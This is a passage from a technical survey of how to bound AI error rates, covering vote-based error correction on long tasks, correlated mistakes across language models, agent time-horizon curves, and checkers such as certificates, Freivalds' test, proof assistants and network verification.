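Suppose the model gives the right answer with probability p and one particular wrong answer otherwise. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer ahead by k, and reverse every vote. The wrong answer now wins by k. The original sequence has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as its mirror image. Since every winning sequence has such a mirror image, these are also the odds that the right answer wins, and therefore

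P(step right) = 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ),

P(all s steps right) = P(step right)ˢ.

With 99 percent accuracy per vote, this gives:

| Winning margin k | Chance of an error at one step | Chance that all 1,048,575 steps are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Each extra vote in the margin divides the error rate by about 99, so a task a thousand times longer would need a margin only one or two votes larger. A margin of 4 also takes few votes, about 4.1 per step on average.

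To choose a model and a margin, Meyerson and colleagues estimated error rates on a random sample of steps. Small models did about as well as more expensive reasoning models, so they picked OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. They needed a margin of 3 for a 95 percent chance of success. That margin is enough if the model errs on no more than about 0.36 percent of votes. They then ran the whole task, and all 1,048,575 moves were correct.

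### Why this budget worked

Several features of the puzzle made the calculation possible. A simple algorithm gives the correct move at every step, so Meyerson and colleagues could measure the error rate on any steps they liked and check the final result. They also gave the model the strategy, so it only had to carry it out. The error rate stayed about the same as they added disks, so they could apply the rate from a sample of steps to the whole run. The wording of the prompt also never changed, whereas rewording alone lowered the accuracy of agents in the Princeton study.

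Splitting the task into single moves also mattered. If each call had to produce 500 moves with 99 percent accuracy on each move, two calls would rarely agree on the entire sequence, and the task would cost more than a hundred times as much by Meyerson and colleagues' formula.

The formula also requires votes on the same step to be independent. Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 sampled steps and found none that it got wrong both times. This was encouraging, but by the rule of three it only limits the rate of double errors to 0.03 percent, which would allow about 300 in the full task.

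The full run produced more double errors than independence predicts. If every step had the same error rate, the first two votes would both be wrong on only one or two steps in the task. There were many more such steps when the program accepted long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Long answers were often a sign of confusion. Roughly one in ten answers longer than about 700 tokens was wrong, compared with about one in a thousand shorter answers. For the final result, the program discarded malformed answers and any longer than 750 tokens, then asked again. This removed some of the double errors but hardly changed the average error rate, because such answers were rare.

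One step still took 18 votes. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and in some answers the model treated the bottom disk of one peg as the top one and so moved disk 13 onto a much smaller disk. These wrong answers gave the same move but different resulting positions. The program counted two answers as the same only if both the move and the position matched, so it split the wrong votes between two candidates. The correct answer eventually won, and more votes increased its lead.

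### When more votes make it worse

If the model gives one wrong answer more often than the right one, voting will usually pick the wrong answer, and requiring a larger margin makes this more likely. Suppose that at one step the model gives the right answer 40 percent of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60 percent. If voting stops once an answer leads by 3 votes, the right answer wins 23 percent of the time. If the required lead is 10 votes, it wins less than 2 percent of the time. If the wrong answers were instead split equally among three alternatives, each would get 20 percent, and the right answer would usually win.

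A single step like this would make the error budget badly wrong while barely changing the average. With 99 percent accuracy on every other step and a margin of 4, the predicted success rate would still be 99 percent, but the true rate would be 16 percent. A random sample of 10,000 of the million steps has less than a 1 percent chance of including this step, so the test used to set the margin would almost certainly miss it.

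Most long tasks also come without a list of steps or a strategy. In a preliminary experiment, Meyerson and colleagues had the model split multiplication problems into smaller ones and vote on both the splits and the answers. With enough votes, it solved all the five-digit problems in the test and 95 percent of the six-digit ones. So a model can sometimes find the steps itself, but arithmetic divides into independent pieces unusually well.

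### Different models, same mistakes

Different models often make the same mistakes, which limits how much voting among them can help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on two large sets of multiple-choice results and measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| Results | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
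|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often when wrong, and so did models with the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more when wrong, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for those similarities. This affects tests in which one model marks another's answers. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, the key overstated the accuracy of weaker models by counting the mistakes they shared with that model as correct.

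For two models with error rates p₁ and p₂ and correlation ρ between their errors,

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose two models each err on 5 percent of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, both err on 0.25 percent of questions, and disagreement between them exposes 95 percent of the first model's errors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both err on about 1.7 percent of questions, and disagreement exposes only about two thirds of the first model's errors.

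Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) used this formula in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* to test whether choosing models from different developers' families reduces shared errors. They had 15 open models judge true and false claims, and read the verdicts with probes, which are simple classifiers that work from a model's internal activity instead of its text. With one type of probe, pairing models across families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. A less correlated partner may be less accurate, in which case the increase in the formula's first term cancels the decrease in the second.

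Gorbett and colleagues also count some shared errors without labels. For example, 61 can't be both less than 72 and greater than 72, so if two models each accept both claims, they share an error. The rate at which both models contradict themselves in this way is a lower limit on the rate of shared errors. But if both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are consistent and the check doesn't detect their shared error.

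Larger panels have the same problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), errors in a panel of nine models had an average correlation of 0.39. By the formula for effective sample size, the panel was worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when the expected number would be less than one if their errors were independent.

The error rate of a majority vote among models with correlated errors doesn't fall to zero as more models are added. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) treats each vote as the sum of a component common to all the agents and an individual one. Adding agents averages out only the individual component. If each agent errs 10 percent of the time and the common component accounts for half the variance, the majority's error rate levels off at about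 3.5 percent.

Even a complete table of correlations between pairs isn't enough to predict how often every model fails. Suppose three models answer four questions, and a cross marks an error:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trio, model A | × | × | | |
| First trio, model B | × | | × | |
| First trio, model C | × | | | × |
| Second trio, model A | | × | × | |
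| Second trio, model B | | × | | × |
| Second trio, model C | | | × | × |

In both trios, each model errs on half of the questions and each pair errs together on a quarter, as expected if errors were independent. But all three models err together on one question in the first trio and on none in the second.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this in general and measures the effect on 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent, while a calculation from the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3 percent. No method that picks one of the models' answers can be right on more than 94.8 percent of these problems. Because there are only 17 such problems, the 5.2 percent is uncertain, with a 95 percent interval of 3.0 to 8.1 percent.

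### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

An agent's work on a realistic task has no fixed list of steps, so researchers often measure length by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR reports a 50 percent time horizon for each agent, the length of task at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simple rule for other lengths. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human task time, much as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying. With a 50 percent horizon of h, its success rate on a task of length t is then

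2^(−t/h).

If this were right, an error budget for long tasks would be easy to draw up, since one measured number would give the success rate at every length. Hamilton (2026) tested the idea on METR's data by adding a shape parameter κ:

2^(−(t/h)^κ).

A constant rate means κ = 1, and a lower value means that the failure rate falls with task length. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and 0.37 for humans. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted this result and withdrew the constant rate. The difference is large for an agent with a 2-hour horizon:

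| | Constant rate | κ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Longest task with 80% success | 39 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Longest task with 99% success | 1.7 minutes | 6 seconds |
| Success on an 8-hour task | 6% | 20% |

METR's own logistic curve fits the data about as well as Hamilton's, but it gives a 99 percent horizon 20 times as long, according to Ord. A user who needs 99 percent reliability can't tell from these data which curve to trust.

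Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) studied 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. If the failure rate per minute of human time were constant, an agent with a 2-hour horizon would fail on about 1 percent of 2-minute tasks and 16 percent of 30-minute ones.

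A falling curve doesn't show that agents become safer as they work, either. Suppose half of tasks have a 50 percent risk of failure in each hour and the other half have a 5 percent risk. In the first hour, 27.5 percent of attempts fail. By the fifth hour, most of the surviving attempts are on the easier tasks, so about 8 percent of all surviving attempts fail in that hour. The overall failure rate has dropped even though the risk in each task is constant.

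A model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks near that length and always failed on another third. If it had a 50% chance of success on every such task, six runs would all have succeeded on only one task in 64.

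Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, uses repeated runs to separate differences in failure rate between tasks from changes in the rate during a task. If each task has its own constant failure rate, two runs of a 1-hour task should both succeed as often as one run of a 2-hour task does. If the rate falls during a task, the two runs should both succeed less often than that. In METR's data, Zhao found no significant sign of a falling rate, and some evidence of a rising one for the strongest models.

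But this comparison assumes that the first hour of a 2-hour task is as hard as a 1-hour task. Zhao tested a similar assumption with chains of simple arithmetic, in which each result feeds into the next calculation. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, and in 573 of 800 when the same steps began a chain of 48. In further tests, Zhao traced most of the drop to the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b got the first 48 steps right about 32 percentage points less often in chains of 96 steps than in chains of 48.

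An error rate measured on short tasks can therefore underestimate the error rate for the same steps in a longer task. When Zhao asked for steps 25 to 48 as a separate task, starting from the correct intermediate value, the error rate returned to about that of a short chain. Meyerson and colleagues' method had a similar advantage because each call received only the current position. Both approaches needed a correct starting point for the next step, which Zhao supplied and Meyerson and colleagues obtained by voting.

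There is too little data on the longest tasks to settle the question. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. It considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that capabilities are getting harder to measure. Zhao proposes that evaluators use tasks that begin with the same steps but differ in length, and record at fixed checkpoints whether each run is still correct. This would show directly whether the early steps become less reliable as the whole task gets longer.

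## Bounds for a single answer from checks and structural assumptions

Voting makes a wrong answer less likely, but it doesn't test the answer itself. For some problems, this can be done by a checker, a procedure that tests a finished answer against the problem without relying on whatever produced it. A checker can provide a per-answer bound, which holds for a particular output and not only on average over many. The impossibility theorems show that data alone can't provide such a bound, but a checker also uses the definition of a correct answer. Without a usable definition, an analyst can still get a bound by assuming something about the correct function, such as a limit on how fast it changes.

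### Answers with certificates

A certifying algorithm returns a certificate along with its answer, and a simpler program can check the two together. Suppose a program reports that the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462 is 21, and gives the multipliers −3 and 7 as a certificate. The checker confirms two facts:

1. 21 divides both numbers, since 1,071 = 21 × 51 and 462 = 21 × 22.
2. −3 × 1,071 + 7 × 462 = 21.

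Any number that divides both 1,071 and 462 also divides the left side of the second equation, so it divides 21 and cannot be larger than 21. This argument is valid whether the answer came from a textbook method, a neural network or a guess.

### Freivalds' test

A checker can also use randomness. Suppose a program multiplies two n × n matrices, A and B, and returns C. Recalculating the product in the usual way takes about n³ multiplications. In the 1970s the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a much faster test. The checker picks a list r of n random zeros and ones, calculates A(Br) and Cr without calculating AB, and rejects C if the two results differ.

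Take A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[2, 0], [1, 2]]. The correct product is [[4, 4], [10, 8]], but the program returns [[4, 4], [10, 9]]. There are four possible lists r:

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | passes |
| (1, 0) | (4, 10) | (4, 10) | passes |
| (0, 1) | (4, 8) | (4, 9) | rejected |
| (1, 1) | (8, 18) | (8, 19) | rejected |

The wrong product passes half the time, and no wrong product of any size passes more often. If C is wrong, then AB − C has a nonzero entry in some row i and column j. Entry i of (AB − C)r is that number times rⱼ, plus terms that don't involve rⱼ. Whatever those terms add up to, at most one of the two values of rⱼ can make the total zero. The probability that a wrong product passes 20 tests is therefore at most (1/2)²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. For matrices with 1,000 rows, 20 tests take about 60 million multiplications, compared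 with a billion for recalculating the product.

The probability comes from the checker's random draws, so it doesn't depend on which matrices users send or how often the program errs. Distribution shift can't change it, and an adversary can't improve on it without knowing the draws in advance. The 20 tests are independent because the checker draws a new list for each one, whereas votes from one model may share a mistake.

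This makes the bounds easy to add. If a task needs a million matrix products and each is tested 30 times, the chance that any wrong product passes all its tests is below 0.1 percent, by the union bound. This holds however the program's errors are correlated.

The limit applies to the chance that a wrong answer passes, not to the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If a program returns a wrong product 999 times out of 1,000, about one in 1,000 of the products that pass 20 tests will be wrong. Ten more tests reduce that share to about one in a million.

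The test also needs exact arithmetic, such as arithmetic on whole numbers. With rounding, A(Br) and Cr can differ slightly even when the product is as accurate as the number format allows. The checker must then accept small differences, so small errors can pass.

### Models trained to convince a verifier

In an interactive proof, a simple program called the verifier puts questions to a more powerful one, the prover, before deciding whether to accept its answer. Computer scientists require two guarantees:

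- **Completeness.** An honest prover can always get the verifier to accept a correct answer.
- **Soundness.** The verifier accepts a wrong answer with a probability of at most s, whatever the prover does.

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train a model to act as the prover. Soundness holds for every question, even against a prover that has unlimited computing power and knows how the verifier works. The model's success rate, however, is only an average over questions. If the verifier accepts the model's answers to a share β of questions, the model is right on at least a share β − s, because the verifier accepts wrong answers to at most a share s.

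They propose two ways to train such a model. In transcript learning, the model imitates records of exchanges that the verifier accepted. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model produces its own answers and proofs, and training reinforces only those the verifier accepts. The reinforcement method can't start from a model that never succeeds, so transcript learning may have to come first.

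Amit and colleagues prove that the number of examples transcript learning needs grows with the inverse square of the permitted failure rate, so halving that rate takes four times as many examples. The proof assumes that the training objective has a simple shape with no misleading local peaks, which is generally not true for deep networks. This makes the forecast of how often the model will succeed less reliable, but soundness doesn't depend on the assumption.

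As a test, Amit and colleagues trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to calculate greatest common divisors and prove each answer. According to Paper Notes' *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, a summary of the work, 96 percent of the answers passed the verifier with the best training method. The kind of certificate shown for 1,071 and 462 works for this task, and checking it involves no chance, so s is zero. A user of such a model would know that the answers that passed were right and could calculate the rest another way.

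This is selective prediction with an answer rate of 96 percent and no errors among the accepted answers. If users start sending harder numbers, the answer rate may fall, but the accepted answers will still be right, which a threshold on a confidence score does not guarantee.

Amit and colleagues also extend the definitions to answers that are nearly right. The verifier must then reject, with probability at least 1 − s, any answer whose error exceeds a set limit. An engineer could enter that limit in an error budget as the size of one source of error.

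### Computer-checked proofs

Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language so that a program can check every step against fixed logical rules. Lean, introduced in 2013, is the most widely adopted program for this. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls the problem Lean addresses a "trust bottleneck", since no mathematician can personally check every result. In *Lean*, de Moura (2026) emphasises that users need to trust only its small central program, the kernel, and that they can export proofs and check them independently.

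Some results need much less machinery. The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using polynomials. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches volume near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map has a polynomial inverse. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample found with the company's Fable model, as Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* reports. The map sends (x, y, z) to three numbers:

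- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. At the second point, for example, the last formula gives 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. The other requirement, that the determinant equals −2 everywhere, can be checked with a brief calculation.

Finding the map was much harder than checking it. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new, Terence Tao notes that the determinant could have had a degree as high as 18. A polynomial of that degree in three variables can have 1,329 non-constant terms, and all of them had to vanish. A general polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 adjustable coefficients, so a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to succeed. Neither this difficulty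 nor Fable's error rate on open problems affects confidence in the result, because the answer can be checked without knowing either.

Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked the map with Isabelle, another proof checker. They also proved that it yields counterexamples in every higher dimension. They make no claim about two dimensions, where the conjecture remains open.

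OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts, produced by an unreleased model and posted on 6 October 2026, were checked less uniformly. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, reports that verification varied from result to result and that OpenAI cautioned that results without formal proofs might contain errors. Within a day the company withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

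Three out of 722 is 0.4 percent, but this includes only the errors that someone found in a day, so it isn't an estimate of the error rate. Finding an error in a long proof can take much longer. A proof checker would immediately reject a step with the wrong sign. For manuscripts with complete formal proofs, the main remaining question is whether the code proves what the text claims.

### What a check leaves open

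A proof checker checks a proof against a formal statement, but that statement may not express what its author meant. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because natural numbers can't be negative. Suppose an engineer uses natural numbers to define the water left in a tank as the contents minus the withdrawals. Lean will accept a proof that the level never falls below zero, however large the withdrawals are. The proof is valid, but it doesn't show whether the tank can meet the demand.

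This risk increases when a model writes the formal statement as well as the proof. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes AxiomProver, a tool that translates a problem from ordinary language into Lean and then develops a proof, while a separate checker verifies every step. The checker doesn't verify the translation, so a person has to read the formal statement, which is usually far shorter than the proof. Formal proofs can also confirm that part of a statement means what was intended. Ramos and colleagues, for instance, proved that the expressions they used for the determinant are the map's partial derivatives.

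For many questions no complete checker exists. A delivery company can easily confirm that a route visits all 50 addresses and is 212 kilometres long, but nobody knows a general way to give a short certificate that no shorter route exists. The survey *State of the Art Report* (2023) cites Adi Shamir's 1992 theorem that interactive proofs exist for every yes-or-no problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. However, the honest prover in the theorem may need an impractical amount of computation.

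The theorem doesn't cover most everyday questions, because it requires a mathematical definition of the correct answer. No equation defines whether a mole in a photograph is benign or whether a summary of a contract is good. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) points out that self-proving models rely on verifiers that people write by hand. A trained verifier could handle more kinds of questions, but someone would have to measure its error rate on a labelled sample, and the bound would again be an average.

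A narrow checker can still rule out some sources of error. For example, a program can recalculate the arithmetic in a tax answer, so the error budget only needs to cover the interpretation of the law.

### Residuals of differential equations

Networks that solve differential equations have an advantage over most others, because the correct output has to satisfy a known equation. Suppose a quantity u changes at a rate f(t) and has a known starting value. A network supplies an approximate solution û with the right starting value. Its residual R(t) is the difference between the rate at which û changes and f(t). Flores, Graf and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Uncertainty Quantification in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, show that the error at any time is the accumulated residual:

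û(T) − u(T) = ∫ R(t) dt, from the starting time to T.

If the residual never exceeds 0.001 in size over ten seconds, the error is at most 0.01. But the residual at one moment is a poor guide to the error at that moment. If the residual is 0.001 for the first second and then zero, the error stays at 0.001 after that first second. In one of Flores and colleagues' examples, some points with the same residual had nearly the largest error and others nearly the smallest.

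How much a residual matters depends on the equation, just as a linear system's condition number determines how much its residual matters. If the rate also includes a term a × u, the bound becomes

|error at time T| ≤ (largest residual) × (e^(aT) − 1)/a.

| Equation | Error after ten seconds, for residuals up to 0.001 |
|---|---|
| u′ = f(t) | at most 0.01 |
| u′ = −u + f(t) | at most 0.001 |
| u′ = u + f(t) | at most 22 |

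In the middle case old errors die away, while in the last one they grow exponentially.

Flores and colleagues describe existing bounds of this kind for linear ordinary differential equations, for some slightly nonlinear ones, and for certain equations with several variables. The bounds depend only on the equation and the residual, so they apply to any network architecture. They assume the equation describes the system well enough, which physicists can test by experiment. They also require a limit on the residual at every moment, but training usually evaluates the residual only at selected points. The analyst can get such a limit by also bounding how fast the residual changes between those points.

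### Distance from the training data

Without an equation, an analyst can assume that the correct function doesn't change too quickly. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving its input by a distance d never changes its output by more than L × d. Suppose the correct function and the network both have this property, and the nearest training example is at distance d from the new input. Between that example and the new input, the correct value can move by L × d in one direction and the network's output by L × d in the other. Therefore

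|error at the new input| ≤ 2 × L × d + error at the training example.

Suppose a power plant's output depends only on air temperature and changes by at most 2.5 megawatts per degree. The nearest training example is 0.4 degrees away, and the network is within 1 megawatt of the true output at that example. The error of this one prediction is then at most 2 × 2.5 × 0.4 + 1, or 3 megawatts. This bound requires no assumption about how often particular temperatures occur.

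Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh (2025) start from this formula in *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks*. They build a network in two parts, one with a controlled Lipschitz constant and one made of splines (curves pieced together from polynomials), and add the two parts' error bounds. A designer can limit the network's own Lipschitz constant by rescaling its weights during training. When Ataei and colleagues trained a network to learn 10 cos(x) without this rescaling, accuracy hardly changed, but the average bound rose from about 10 to about 2,400.

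No one can rescale the correct function, so its Lipschitz constant must come from somewhere else. A physicist may be able to derive it. In practice, as Ataei and colleagues acknowledge, it comes from an estimate based on the training data. This is risky because, with noise-free data, the steepest slope between two training examples can't exceed the true constant but may be well below it. They tested the effect by using only part of the estimated constant for 10 cos(x) with some added noise:

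| Share of the constant used | Average bound | Errors beyond the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.52 | 44.5% |
| 50% | 2.32 | 6.6% |
| 100% | 8.98 | 1.5% |

They attribute the last 1.5 percent to the noise. The network's root-mean-square error was about 0.58 in every row, so measuring its accuracy would not have shown that the constant was too low.

With the full constant, the average bound was about 15 times the typical error. In another experiment, a network learned cos(x) from 1,000 examples with a typical error of about 0.03, but the average bound was 2.07. Guessing zero for every x would never be off by more than 1, so this bound has no practical value. It is so loose partly because the method measures distance from only ten selected examples. With all 1,000, the simple formula would typically give about 0.04, if the network never changes faster than the cosine does.

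That many examples can closely cover the range of a single input variable, but the number needed grows with each added variable as fast as it does for localised conformal methods. For text, the assumption is doubtful because changing one digit, as from 7,919 (prime) to 7,917 (not prime), can change the correct answer.

### Answering only when every consistent rule agrees

A learner can avoid errors altogether if the form of the correct rule is known and the learner may decline to answer. Suppose a circuit breaker trips whenever the current exceeds some fixed but unknown value. In tests, the highest current at which it held was 10.2 amperes, and the lowest at which it tripped was 10.8. Every threshold between those values is consistent with the tests, so the learner can safely answer "holds" up to 10.2 and "trips" from 10.8 up, and it declines in between. With 99 tests at currents spread at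 random over a range, it would decline about 2 percent of new currents from that range.

Rivest and Sloan proposed this kind of learning in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully* (1988), and El-Yaniv and Wiener developed it for selective prediction in *On the Foundations of Noise-Free Selective Classification* (2010). The learner keeps every rule that fits the data and answers only when they all agree. It answers as many questions as any learner can without risking an error, because when two consistent rules disagree, either could be correct.

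How often the learner must decline to answer depends on how many rules it has to consider. Suppose the inputs are points on a circle, and a straight line separates the "yes" points from the "no" points. If every labelled point so far is a "no", a line can still separate any new point from all of them, so the new point could be a "yes". The learner therefore has to decline every time, however many points it has seen. Large neural networks are at least as flexible, since they can often fit even randomly assigned labels. If the learner had to consider every rule such a network can represent, it would answer almost nothing beyond its training examples.

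The guarantee also requires that the correct rule is among those considered and that no label is wrong. If the breaker trips at 10.5 amperes but someone recorded that it held at 10.7, the learner will confidently give the wrong answer for 10.6. A breaker's manufacturer can use the design to justify assuming a fixed threshold. For tax questions, nobody has a short list of candidate rules that is sure to include the correct one.

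Ataei and colleagues similarly define the ideal error bound for a numerical output as the largest difference between the network's output and the value of any permitted function that fits the data. They note that this bound is generally intractable to calculate, so they consider only Lipschitz functions.

### Verifying a network over a region

Formal verification proves a limit on a network's output for every input in a region, including inputs that nobody has tested. The simplest method pushes intervals through the network, as in interval arithmetic. Take a tiny network with one input x between 0 and 2, and the output

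max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1).

The first term lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic limits the output to between −1 and 2. The true range is only 0 to 1, because the two terms rise together. Splitting the region into smaller pieces recovers some of the lost precision:

| Pieces | Proven range of the output |
|---|---|
| 1 | −1 to 2 |
| 2 | 0 to 2 |
| 4 | 0 to 1.5 |
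| 8 | 0 to 1.25 |

Tighter methods such as CROWN enclose each part of the network between sloping lines instead of constants.

An exact calculation is possible for networks built from functions like max(0, x), because they divide the input space into regions in which the output is a linear function. Kofnov, Kapla and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks*, use this to bound how the output varies when the inputs are noisy, which is the part of an uncertainty budget that metrologists calculate from input uncertainties. Their bounds are guaranteed, while estimates from large Monte Carlo samples strayed outside them in places. But the number of regions can grow roughly as

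(width of the widest layer)^(number of inputs × number of layers).

For three layers of 12 units, this is about 3 million with two inputs and about 9 trillion with four. An exact calculation is infeasible for a photograph with thousands of pixels.

Verification bounds a network's output but not how far that output is from the truth. Ataei and colleagues stress this difference when they compare CROWN with their own method. For example, a verifier may prove that a network labels every image near a given photograph of a mole "benign" even if the mole is malignant.

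To turn such a proof into an error bound, an analyst needs the correct answer for every input in the region. For the tax network in *Spec2Weights*, the tax schedule gives those answers. For a handwritten digit, someone can label one image as a 3 and assume that no image within a small distance of it shows a different digit. If the verifier then proves that the network answers 3 for every image within that distance, all of those answers are right under that assumption. The Lipschitz bound likewise combines a limit on how much the network's output changes, which a program can prove, with a limit on how much the correct answer changes, which someone has to assume.

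People can check the assumption about digits by looking at altered images, at least for very small distances. But a new image is unlikely to lie that close to a labelled one, so the bound rarely covers the images users send.

### Whether such a bound describes the network

The bounds from these methods describe the checker or the assumption and leave the network's own reliability unknown. Freivalds' test, for example, gives the same bound for a program that prints random matrices. Similarly, Amit and colleagues define soundness as a property of the verifier, and only the average success rate as a property of the model.

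Numerical analysts have long worked this way. The residual bound for a linear system uses only the equations and the returned solution, so it holds even if the solution was a guess. An engineer learns how far off that solution could be, but nothing about the program's next answer. A user who plans to send a network 1,000 problems therefore also needs to know how many answers will pass the check. A labelled sample can estimate that, but distribution shift can make the estimate wrong.

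The objection is stronger when it concerns mistakes in the checker. *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016) discusses the infinite regress of requiring every checker to be checked by another, and notes that an error in a self-verifying checker might cause it to wrongly approve itself. In practice, people keep the checker small and compare several written by different people. The Jacobian counterexample passed checks in both Lean and Isabelle, so a flaw in one of them would not be enough to undermine it.

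People are less dependable checkers. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that work on verifying model outputs often assumes the checker makes no mistakes. If a reader overlooks 10 percent of wrong proofs, s is 10 percent. The same person may miss the same mistakes on a second reading, whereas a second run of Freivalds' test with new random numbers is independent of the first.

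The comparison with numerical analysis is weakest for assumptions about the correct function. Bounding the truncation error of a slope formula also requires a limit on the second derivative, but for eˣ the analyst can calculate that limit from the function itself. When the correct function is known only through training examples, the limit has to come from outside them. An engineer might defend a limit of 2.5 megawatts per degree with an argument from thermodynamics, but no one has a similar argument for how quickly a diagnosis can change from one photograph of a mole to the next.
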